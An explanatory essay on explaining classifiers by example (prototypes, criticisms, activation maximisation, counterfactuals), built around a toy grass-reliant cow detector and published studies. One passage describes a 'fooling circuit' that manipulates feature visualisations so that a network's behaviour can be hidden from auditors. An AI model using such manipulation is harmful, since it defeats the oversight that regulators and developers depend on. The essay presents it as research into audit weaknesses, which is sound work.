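# Explaining a Model by Example: Prototypes, Counterfactuals and Inputs It Treats as Equivalent

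## What a model's concept is and how it can differ from the intended one

Explanation by example is a family of methods that show people how a machine-learning model sorts its inputs. They present particular inputs, such as a photograph that the model scores as a very typical cow or two nearly identical photographs that it labels differently, instead of describing the model's rule in words or formulas. People need these methods because no one writes the rule by hand. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's answers match a collection of labelled examples, and the resulting rule may not be the one the makers had in mind.

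The simplest model to discuss is a classifier, a function that takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and computes a score s(x). A cow classifier, for example, outputs "cow" if the score is above 0 and "not a cow" otherwise. (A classifier with many classes computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score.) The inputs with a score of exactly 0 form the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the label changes.

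The model's concept of a cow is the set of all inputs on the "cow" side of that surface. Calling this set a concept doesn't imply that the model understands what a cow is. The intended concept is the set of inputs that the people responsible for the model would say should be labeled "cow". The disagreement region, where the two sets differ, contains the cows that the model misses and the non-cows that it labels "cow".

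### A cow detector that leans on grass

A made-up detector with only two inputs makes these definitions concrete. Let a be the evidence of the animal in a picture and g the share of the picture that is grass, both running from 0 to 1. The detector computes

s = 2a + 3g − 2.5

and outputs "cow" if s is above 0. The intended rule ignores grass: the label should be "cow" if a is above 0.5. Suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands in a pasture, at (a, g) = (1, 0.9), and that every photograph without a cow has little grass in it, at (0, 0.1).

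| Picture | a | g | Score | Model's label | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture (training) | 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | cow | cow |
| No cow, little grass (training) | 0 | 0.1 | −2.2 | not a cow | not a cow |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | not a cow | cow |
| Empty pasture | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | cow | not a cow |

Both rules classify every training picture correctly, but the model gets the beach and the empty pasture wrong, and these are two of many such errors. All possible pictures can be plotted in a square, with a along the bottom and g up the side. The intended boundary is the vertical line at a = 0.5, while the model's boundary slopes from g = 0.83 on the left edge down to g = 0.17 on the right. The lines cross in the middle. The two wedges between them form the disagreement region, which covers a third of the square and contains no training pictures.

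The example is based on *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled cows in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

Grass is a spurious feature in the toy model because it correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but machine-learning researchers mostly use the term differently. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on causation. The most common complaint about a correlation, made in 126 papers, was that it fails to hold on new data. Others objected that the feature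 is irrelevant to the task (104), that using it does harm (80) or that a human would not use it (53), and some papers gave more than one reason. Bell and Wang conclude that what counts as spurious depends on what the developer wants. That seems right for the cow detector, since grass would be a good cue if the detector's job were to pick out fields where a farmer might look for cattle.

A spurious feature can also carry real information. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person holding an umbrella in visible sunshine, which may lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy. An umbrella is decent evidence of rain, but the model is wrong to give it more weight than the sunshine.

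Concept misgeneralization occurs when training yields a concept that fits the training data but departs from the intended one on other inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general situation using two settings of a model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that both perform well on the training data but give different answers on the test data. Which setting training reaches depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, the tendency of its design and training method to favour some rules over others. Goal misgeneralization is the special case in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, rather than simply losing competence.

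### Why ordinary tests miss the difference

Developers normally check a classifier on held-out data, a random part of their collection that they set aside before training and use afterwards to measure the model's error. If the test labels follow the intended concept, the expected error equals the probability that a test input falls in the disagreement region. That probability depends on how often such inputs appear in the collection. A region of beach pictures could cover a third of all possible pictures and still add nothing to the measured error if the collection contains no beach pictures. Including a few would barely help. If one picture in a thousand falls in the region, a test set of a thousand has about a 37 percent chance of containing none, and even a developer who measures the error rate exactly will see an accuracy of 99.9 percent and probably be satisfied with it.

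Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, based their account of shortcuts on this gap. They sort possible decision rules by where they fail. Most fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on held-out data of the same sort because they have overfitted. A shortcut works on both but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, where the intended rule would still work. In their toy example, a small neural network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with this layout but did no better than chance once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, as the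 moons were smaller. Nothing in those images favoured shape over position or pixel count, but people expect shape to matter.

Other names for the same failure include the Clever Hans effect and simplicity bias. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the communities using these names mostly cite their own work.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two reasons why a model might learn a shortcut. Sometimes the spurious feature improves test accuracy. For example, doctors draw ink around skin lesions they already suspect, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse. In other cases the intended rule would score just as well, but the data don't favor it over the shortcut. The paper calls this underspecification, and the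 cow detector is an example of it.

To show that underspecification happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same data with the same code. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. Their accuracy on the usual test images averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The copies were also tested on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. For the classes that both collections share, two copies gave different labels to an average of 24.5 percent of the usual images and 50.9 percent of the ObjectNet ones. When two copies disagree about an image with one right label, at least one of them is not applying the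 intended concept correctly.

Part of that jump is expected, because models that make more mistakes have more room to differ. But the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet also varied more than randomly scattered mistakes would explain (p = 0.002), which was not true on the usual images.

Scale reduces the problem somewhat. A larger model with much more pre-training data showed the same pattern at a lower level, with disagreement between its copies rising from 9.4 to 25.3 percent, though the copies shared a pre-trained starting point and so would have been more alike regardless of scale. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that scale cannot eliminate the problem, because far more rules fit any finite sample than are correct.

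A test can find the disagreement region if its designer knows roughly where to look. Beery and colleagues split photographs from automatic wildlife cameras by location. The classifier mislabelled 19 percent of the animals in photographs taken on other days by the cameras that had supplied its training images, and 41 percent in photographs from new cameras in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal cut both error rates by more than half, but the ratio between them stayed as high, so the background outside the crop cannot be the whole cause of the gap.

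Current vision models also use the background as evidence, but less than the toy cow detector, which puts a weight of 3 on grass and 2 on the animal. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that fitted them less and less well, and tested 35 models. Every model lost accuracy as the mismatch grew, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-fitting and worst-fitting backgrounds. When the researchers removed the object from the picture, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3 percent of the time, whereas random guessing among a thousand classes would be right 0.1 percent of the time. But placing objects on a blank background lowered accuracy by only about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, so these models get most of their evidence from the object. The results on mismatch need some care, because the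 researchers measured it by how image classifiers arrange their classes internally, and the curve looked different when they used distances from a dictionary-like taxonomy instead.

### Explaining the rule with examples

Looking inside the model does not automatically avoid the problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) imagines an English-to-Spanish translation system whose training data contains only male doctors and no men who are not doctors. A neuron in this system that makes it choose the masculine article could be responding to doctors or to men. The first explanation suggests a bias and the second does not, but they make the same predictions on data like the training data. Deciding between them requires sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not.

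Heat maps, a common way of explaining image classifiers, have a related weakness. A heat map colours the regions of a picture that mattered to the output. One basic version, described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), uses the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, so the brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. For the cow detector, the gradient is 2 for the animal and 3 for grass in every picture, which shows that grass counts. Other versions estimate how much each part contributed. Multiplying weight by value gives 2 for the animal and 2.7 for the grass in the pasture photograph, but 2 and 0 on the beach. The beach map would therefore highlight the cow, even though the model labelled that picture "not a cow". The model made this error because grass was missing, and a heat map cannot highlight something that is not in the picture.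 Heat maps have helped researchers find spurious features, including a metal token on chest X-rays. However, as *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021) explains, they mark the part of the image that the model relies on without showing how it uses that part. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw the maps mentioned the highlighted features more often, but each map concerned a single image, and the study warns that viewers may give less weight to whatever is not highlighted.

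An explanation by example shows whole inputs with the model's labels, and the viewer must compare those labels with the ones a person would give. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, distinguishes types of example by whether their features are similar to those of the input in question and whether the model's prediction is the same.

A prototype is an example that represents a class. The cow in the pasture would be a natural choice for the toy detector, and it is also a very good example of a cow under the intended rule. The test of a prototype is therefore whether a viewer could learn from it that the detector relies partly on grass. However, *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) points out that most methods select prototypes from the dataset without using the model.

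A counterfactual is a version of an input, usually changed as little as possible, that the model labels differently. For example, a cow detector's answer flips when the grass under the cow is removed. To compare the model's concept with the intended one, we can ask whether the same change would also change a person's answer.

In the remaining combination, two inputs have very different features but get the same prediction, such as the pasture with the cow and the pasture without it. Such pairs can be used to test how little two inputs can have in common, to a human eye, while the model still treats them as equivalent.

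## Prototypes: examples that stand for a class

There are three ways to get a prototype. A program can select one from a collection of real inputs, a network can learn one during training, or an optimiser can synthesise one by changing an image to maximise the model's score. All three tend to produce typical or extreme members of a class, which usually don't reveal a faulty concept.

The cow detector's natural prototype, a cow in a pasture, shows why. Both the detector and the intended rule label it "cow", as we would expect, because training favours rules that get such pictures right. A viewer who sees a good picture of a cow has no reason to think about the grass.

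### Selecting typical cases and exceptions

The most direct method is to pick a few real examples that summarise a large collection. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that prototypes alone rarely capture a complex collection. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore also picks "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly.

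The method relies on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of points differ. It requires a kernel k(x, y), a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a collection of n inputs x and a set of m prototypes z,

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

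The choice of prototypes doesn't affect the first term, the average similarity within the collection. The total is small when the prototypes resemble the collection (the middle term) but not one another (the last term). MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the input that lowers the total most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this search achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible value of a rescaled version of the objective.

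To find criticisms, the program computes a witness function, which shows where the two sets differ:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ).

A positive value means the collection has more inputs like x than the prototypes suggest, and a negative value means it has fewer. The program picks inputs where f is far from zero, with a bonus for variety so that the criticisms don't all resemble one another.

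Suppose a collection has nine pictures of cows in pastures and one of a cow on a beach. Let the similarity be 0.7 between two different pasture pictures, 0.1 between a pasture picture and the beach picture, and 1 between any picture and itself. Each pasture picture has an average similarity of 0.67 to the collection, and the beach picture has 0.19, so the program selects a pasture picture as the prototype. The witness function is then 0.67 − 0.7 = −0.03 at each of the other pasture pictures and 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 at the beach picture, so the beach picture is the criticism. Running the detector on the beach picture reveals the fault, because it outputs "not a cow".

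However, MMD-critic selected the beach picture because it was unusual, without using the detector. It could not have selected such a picture from the detector's training data, which contain no beach cows. In their slides on the method, Kim and colleagues list model-dependent kernels as future work. A simpler option would be to apply the method to the pictures in a large unlabelled collection that the model labels "cow". The prototypes and criticisms would then describe the model's concept of a cow, and could include empty pastures.

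The human evidence for criticisms is thin. In a pilot study, participants assigned each new picture to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. They were right 87.5 percent of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with prototypes only, 55 percent with a random sample and 56 percent with all the images. The paper reports four participants. Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides of the same title, reports three and lists the small number among the open questions. With so few people, the gap between 75 and 87.5 percent could easily be chance. The task also tested whether people learned how the groups differ, which is easier than noticing that a model has learned the wrong difference.

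Inputs close to the decision boundary can also supplement prototypes, but they are informative only if a person finds them easy to label. A complete cow with 17 percent grass and an empty field with 83 percent grass both lie on the cow detector's boundary. A person would easily label either one, so the detector's score of 0 suggests that it is using something besides the animal. The boundary also passes through (0.5, 0.5), a half-visible animal on half a field of grass, but this input is less informative because it is borderline under the intended rule too.

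### Learning prototypes as part of the classifier

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built prototypes into the classifier itself. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, so an explanation can take the form "this head looks like that head".

A standard image network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each describing one patch. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. ProtoPNet finds the patch closest to the prototype and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score,

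log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where the small constant ε keeps the score finite at a distance of zero. With natural logarithms, a distance of 1 scores about 0.7 and a distance of 0.1 about 4.6. There are ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of the similarity scores for each species. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a head prototype for its species, and its wing scored 4.4 against a wing prototype.

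Training has three stages:

1. The network and the prototypes change together. Besides penalising wrong labels, the training objective rewards photographs that have a patch close to a prototype of their own species, and penalises patches that are close to prototypes of other species.
2. A prototype is at this point only a list of numbers, which nobody can look at. A projection step replaces it with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of its species, so that the program can show a viewer the corresponding piece of a real photograph.
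3. The weights of the final layer change again, while everything else stays fixed. This stage pushes the weights between each prototype and the other species towards zero.

Chen and colleagues prove that projection does not alter confident, correct predictions if it moves the prototypes only slightly. On bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without prototypes, and it was more accurate for two of the six networks.

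The main argument for this design is that its explanations are faithful, because ProtoPNet uses its prototypes to compute the label. An explanation constructed after training may not match how the model works. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such part-prototype models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data.

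Showing parts is also better than showing whole pictures for finding spurious features. A ProtoPNet trained on the cow photographs might learn a patch of grass as a prototype, and anyone who saw grass listed as evidence for "cow" would notice the problem. Chen and colleagues found some prototypes that corresponded to background patches, which they could remove automatically because the most similar training patches came from a mixture of classes. Grass in the cow data would probably survive this pruning because nearly all the grassy patches come from cow pictures, so it would remain visible in the explanations.

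All this depends on the viewer seeing in the patch what the network responds to. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) say that ProtoPNet should rate two patches as similar if and only if a human would. They found failures in both directions.

Their more worrying experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces in an image. They compressed only the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, as might happen if a dataset combined two sources, so the traces became a spurious feature. Three ProtoPNets trained on these data reached 80 to 82 percent accuracy on test images compressed in the same pattern, but only 45 to 50 percent when all the test images were uncompressed. Only the images of half the species differed between the two tests, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 points. Yet the explanations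 for the compressed images looked sensible, matching bird parts to similar bird parts. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, the similarity scores in their examples fell sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to a person. The prototypes had encoded the compression traces, which a viewer could not have discovered by looking at them.

Hoffmann and colleagues made a network match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach by adding noise too faint for people to see. The network still labeled the image correctly. They then tried to move at least one of an image's five strongest prototypes to a different place, and succeeded for 99.5 percent of 200 test images with one network and 93 percent with another. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut these rates to 34 and 27 percent, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

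Hoffmann and colleagues concede that neural networks are known to be vulnerable to such noise, and they don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Randomly compressing half the training images also made the similarity scores much more stable, with accuracy of 75 to 78 percent. But this remedy works only if the developer already knows about the compression. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead adds a further explanation to each learned prototype, which implicitly accepts that the patch alone can be ambiguous.

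### Synthesising the input with the highest score

Activation maximisation starts from an image, often random noise, and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation of a chosen unit. The unit can be a single neuron, a group of neurons or the output for a class. The program changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes the goal as finding an image x* that maximises the activation while satisfying a regulariser, a term that favours images with certain properties. We can write this as

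x* = argmax [activation(x) − R(x)],

where R(x) is a penalty on images that lack those properties.

Without R, the result is often meaningless noise. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) surveys many regularisers. Some penalise extreme pixel values or large differences between neighbouring pixels, and others blur the updates to remove fine patterns. A more elaborate approach searches only among images that a separate generator network can produce, which gives more natural colours and shapes. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that people can read these images intuitively only because of the regularisation. A synthesised cow may therefore look like a cow partly because of the regulariser.

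Even a perfect search for the highest score can miss the fault. The cow detector's score is highest at (1, 1), a complete cow with as much grass as possible, and lowest at (0, 0). Now consider a much better detector with the score 4.9a + 0.1g − 2.5, which almost ignores grass:

| Picture | a | g | Score of the grass-reliant detector | Score of the better detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
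| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 2.4 |
| Empty pasture | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −2.4 |

Activation maximisation without a regulariser would produce the same picture with the same score for both detectors, so nobody could tell from the picture which detector would fail on the beach.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this point in *Don't trust your eyes*. In their setup, a user knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them, and wants to predict its activation on other inputs. Guessing halfway between the two extremes is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses the two known inputs can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly identifying which extreme a new input's activation is closer to. The same is true of linear functions with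 more than one input, such as the two cow detectors. Such guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, for example that the function is linear with a single input.

These are worst-case results, and a regulariser can sometimes help. If we subtract 2.5(a² + g²) from the score to penalise both features, the grass-reliant detector's best picture moves to (0.4, 0.6), which has more grass than animal and lies in the disagreement region. The better detector's best picture moves to (0.98, 0.02), a cow with almost no grass. But a regulariser that keeps pictures realistic can undo this. If it allows only pictures in which animal and grass vary together as they did in training, the best picture for both detectors is again the cow in the pasture.

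### Are synthesised images reliable in practice?

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a developer can make images synthesised by activation maximisation display almost anything. They built a "fooling circuit" around a unit that responds to feathers. A small classifier detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a synthesised image. The circuit then passes on the feather unit's activation for photographs and a donut unit's activation for synthesised images. Visualising the combined unit would therefore produce a donut, even though the unit responds to feathers in photographs. The classifier labelled 99.49 percent of new images correctly, and adding such circuits throughout the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

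A different manipulation did not need a classifier. Synthesised images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added components that stay inactive until the activation is unusually high. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy. Both manipulations require access to the model, and Geirhos and colleagues say such an attack may rarely be plausible. However, a company could use one to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator during an audit.

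To see whether unmanipulated networks have a similar problem, they fed synthesised images for each class into the network Inception-V1 and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The synthesised images scored near 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the network. In many of those layers, the activations for a synthesised cat were no closer to those for a photograph of a cat than the activations for a photograph of a pizza were. The scores rose only in the last third.

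Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion seems too strong for a test of one visualisation method on the output units of one network. Two images can also share the feature that matters for the label and differ in most other ways. But the low similarity in the middle layers is hard to dismiss, because those layers supposedly respond to parts of objects.

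*Feature Visualization* (2017), which introduced the visualisation method that Geirhos and colleagues tested, acknowledged that the method could not give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the images are useful for exploration but recommend against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They also advise combining the images with real examples, though they note that a developer can manipulate those too.

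### Comparing synthesised images with real ones

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn from synthesised images and from natural photographs in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw 18 reference images for one feature map of Inception-V1 (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the image), nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82 percent of the time with synthesised reference images and 92 percent with natural photographs, and they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and participants without reference images did little better than that.

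A further experiment with 23 people found similar accuracy, 72 percent for synthesised images and 91 percent for natural ones. Participants who knew about neural networks did no better than those who did not. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy dropped to about 65 percent for synthesised images and 73 percent for natural ones, so showing several examples and some opposites helps.

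One objection is that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to understand how models behave on natural inputs. Synthesised images are also not useless, despite the impossibility result of Geirhos and colleagues, since participants who saw them in the experiment were right 82 percent of the time, well above chance.

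The choice of test photographs is a bigger limitation when the aim is to find a wrong concept. Borowski and colleagues took the photographs from the extremes of each feature map's range because they wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve. In a test like this for the cow detector, participants would choose between a cow in a pasture and a picture with neither cow nor grass. They would answer correctly whether they thought the detector responded to cows or to grass. Participants could therefore score 92 percent with the wrong idea of what a unit detects.

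Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how real examples can lead to this kind of mistake. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treat each number as the activation of a neuron, and they searched for the sentences that most activated neuron 221. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each collection suggested a clear but different account of what the neuron responds to.

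Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets made up of a neuron's top-activating sentences, compared with 14 percent of random sets. But the pattern usually depended on which collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Arbitrary combinations of neurons gave patterns about as often as single neurons did (82 percent).

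Bolukbasi and colleagues found several causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the top sentences from different collections come from different parts of that space. Sentences that lie close together tend to be about similar things, so the most extreme sentences in any direction often share a topic. People also see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators reported far more patterns than others.

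*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) takes the result to mean that none of these patterns reflects what a neuron encodes. But Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions along which the same words steadily rose or fell in frequency in all four collections, and they recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

That advice works well for the cow detector. In a collection of farm photographs, the highest scores go to cows in pastures. In a collection of landscapes without animals, they go to empty pastures, which shows that grass alone can be enough for the label "cow". In a collection of beach photographs, the top pictures show cows, but the highest score is only −0.5. The last two collections expose the fault because they separate the animal from the grass, which the farm photographs don't. It is hard to choose such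 collections before knowing which features are spurious.

### Searching for words instead of pixels

Recent work on synthesised explanations tries to avoid both illegible images and dependence on a collection. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a description of an image instead of adjusting its pixels. BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws a picture from the completed sentence. The classifier scores the picture, and the program adjusts an input to BERT so that its next choice of words will raise the score. Another model then captions the best pictures and uses the captions to write a report on what the classifier relies on. The search takes about ten minutes per class and uses none of the classifier's training data.

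In one test, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 30 classes and counted how many activated the right class. For 15 classes where the classifier relies on features of the object itself, images generated from DEXTER's descriptions succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for images generated from the class name alone. For 15 classes where it relies on spurious features, the rates were 63 percent and 43 percent. We would expect this larger gap if DEXTER's search was finding words for the spurious features, although the results varied a lot between classes. For the class "dog sled", none of the five features that mattered most to one classifier included a sled. The dataset's creators had already marked all five as spurious, so DEXTER illustrated a known fault.

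The words can also help to correct a classifier. Blond men are rare in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and a blond-hair classifier trained in the ordinary way was only 47.7 percent accurate on its worst group. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words to find images from the neglected groups and retrained the classifier with more emphasis on them, which raised its worst-group accuracy to 91.3 percent. A method that takes keywords from captions of misclassified images reached 90.4 percent, so DEXTER's main advantage is that it can find the words without any images, although the retraining still requires them.

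DEXTER's pictures depend on Stable Diffusion's biases as well as on the classifier. If Stable Diffusion usually draws cows in fields, grass will appear whether or not the classifier uses it. Carnemolla and colleagues checked for such effects by starting the search with misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and found that it still reached features relevant to the class. They also added the most prominent cue from each report to the image description, and the classifier's activation rose. This second check is more useful for spurious features because it tests whether the classifier responds to the cue in the report.

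There is less evidence that people would discover a fault from the reports. Carnemolla and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties, some of them on data with a gender imbalance. Participants rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they had learned about the biases beforehand. A stricter test would withhold that information. For example, researchers can implant a fault in a model and ask people to identify it from synthesised images.

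## Counterfactuals and the smallest change that flips a decision

In the strict sense, a counterfactual is the nearest input to a given one that the model labels differently. Prototypes usually come from well inside a class, where the model's concept and the intended one tend to agree. Counterfactuals lie at the model's decision boundary, so they are better suited to finding faults. Wherever that boundary differs from the intended one, the model mislabels the inputs just to one side of it.

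### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The applicant does not need to know how the model works internally.

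To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, a program solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate and y′ is the score we want. The squared difference penalises candidates that miss this target, and d(x, x′) penalises those far from the original. λ sets the balance between the two penalties. In practice, the program finds the best candidate for one value of λ, then increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. It changes only the input, not the model.

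Take the cow detector, s = 2a + 3g − 2.5, and the cow in the pasture at (1, 0.9), which scores 2.2. The target is 0, the score at the boundary. If d is the squared straight-line distance, the best candidate still scores 0.96 with λ = 0.1, but only 0.16 with λ = 1 and 0.02 with λ = 10. The candidates approach the nearest boundary point along the direction of the weights, (2, 3). The full step is

−(2.2 / (2² + 3²)) × (2, 3) = (−0.34, −0.51),

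which leads to (0.66, 0.39). Just beyond this point the detector outputs "not a cow", although the intended label is still "cow" because a is above 0.5.

This counterfactual is therefore in the disagreement region, but a viewer could easily misread it. Part of the cow has disappeared along with more than half of the grass, so the viewer might conclude that the detector needs to see the whole animal. Other distance measures and other restrictions on the search give different answers for the same picture and the same detector:

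| Features that may change | Distance | Nearest boundary point | What changes in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Straight line | (0.66, 0.39) | Part of the cow and over half of the grass disappear |
| Both | Sum of the two changes | (1, 0.17) | Most of the grass disappears |
| Both | Sum, with grass counted double | (0, 0.83) | The cow disappears, with a little of the grass |
| Grass only | Any | (1, 0.17) | Most of the grass disappears |
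| Animal only | Any | None | Even without a cow, the score is 0.2 |

A viewer who sees an intact cow lose its label when the grass is removed will notice the fault. The version that counts grass double makes the same detector look sensible, because the label changes when the cow disappears. The only clue to the fault is that the grass also shrinks from 0.9 to 0.83, which most people would miss. The failed search in the last row shows that the grass in this picture is enough for the label "cow".

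Wachter and colleagues found that the choice of distance measure mattered just as much for a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. Its inputs are race (coded 0 for white and 1 for black), grade-point average before law school and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One black student had a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With an ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual raised the grade-point average to an unrealistic 5.3 and barely changed the exam score. Dividing each squared change by the feature's standard deviation instead gave a grade-point average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

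They recommend a third distance,

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median in the data. Dividing by it makes changes cheaper in features that naturally vary a lot. Adding up absolute changes instead of squares favours answers that alter only a few features. For the same student, this distance left the grade-point average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.5.

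All three counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which revealed that the network used race. But the same network's counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change a feature is no evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

### Possible worlds and causal counterfactuals

The word "counterfactual" has older meanings that can cause confusion. The philosopher David Lewis popularised the term in 1973 (Shukla, 2025, *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*). Freiesleben (2020) summarises Lewis's account in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*: the sentence "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Close worlds keep the laws of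 nature and most of the facts. Lewis admitted that this loose notion of closeness was the theory's weak spot.

The search for a counterfactual explanation goes in the opposite direction, starting from a different label and looking for the nearest conditions that would produce it. It also compares lists of numbers instead of whole worlds, so the nearest input may be one that could never occur. For example, before Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two codes, their search returned values for race such as −0.3.

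In a causal counterfactual, changing one feature also changes whatever depends on it. To work one out, we usually infer the background conditions from the actual case, change the chosen feature, and compute the consequences. Taking the cow out of a real pasture uncovers the grass behind it, so the picture moves from (1, 0.9) to (0, 1) and scores 0.5. If only the first feature changed, the picture would move to (0, 0.9) and score 0.2.

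Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that nearest counterfactuals show people who want advice where they need to get to but not how to get there. They propose searching instead for the smallest set of actions that would change the decision. But *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that their method needs a full causal model, which is often unavailable. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. That seems reasonable when the aim is to examine a model's concept, since a developer can test the model on a picture of a cow without grass regardless of how such a picture might come about.

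### Validity, minimality, sparsity and diversity

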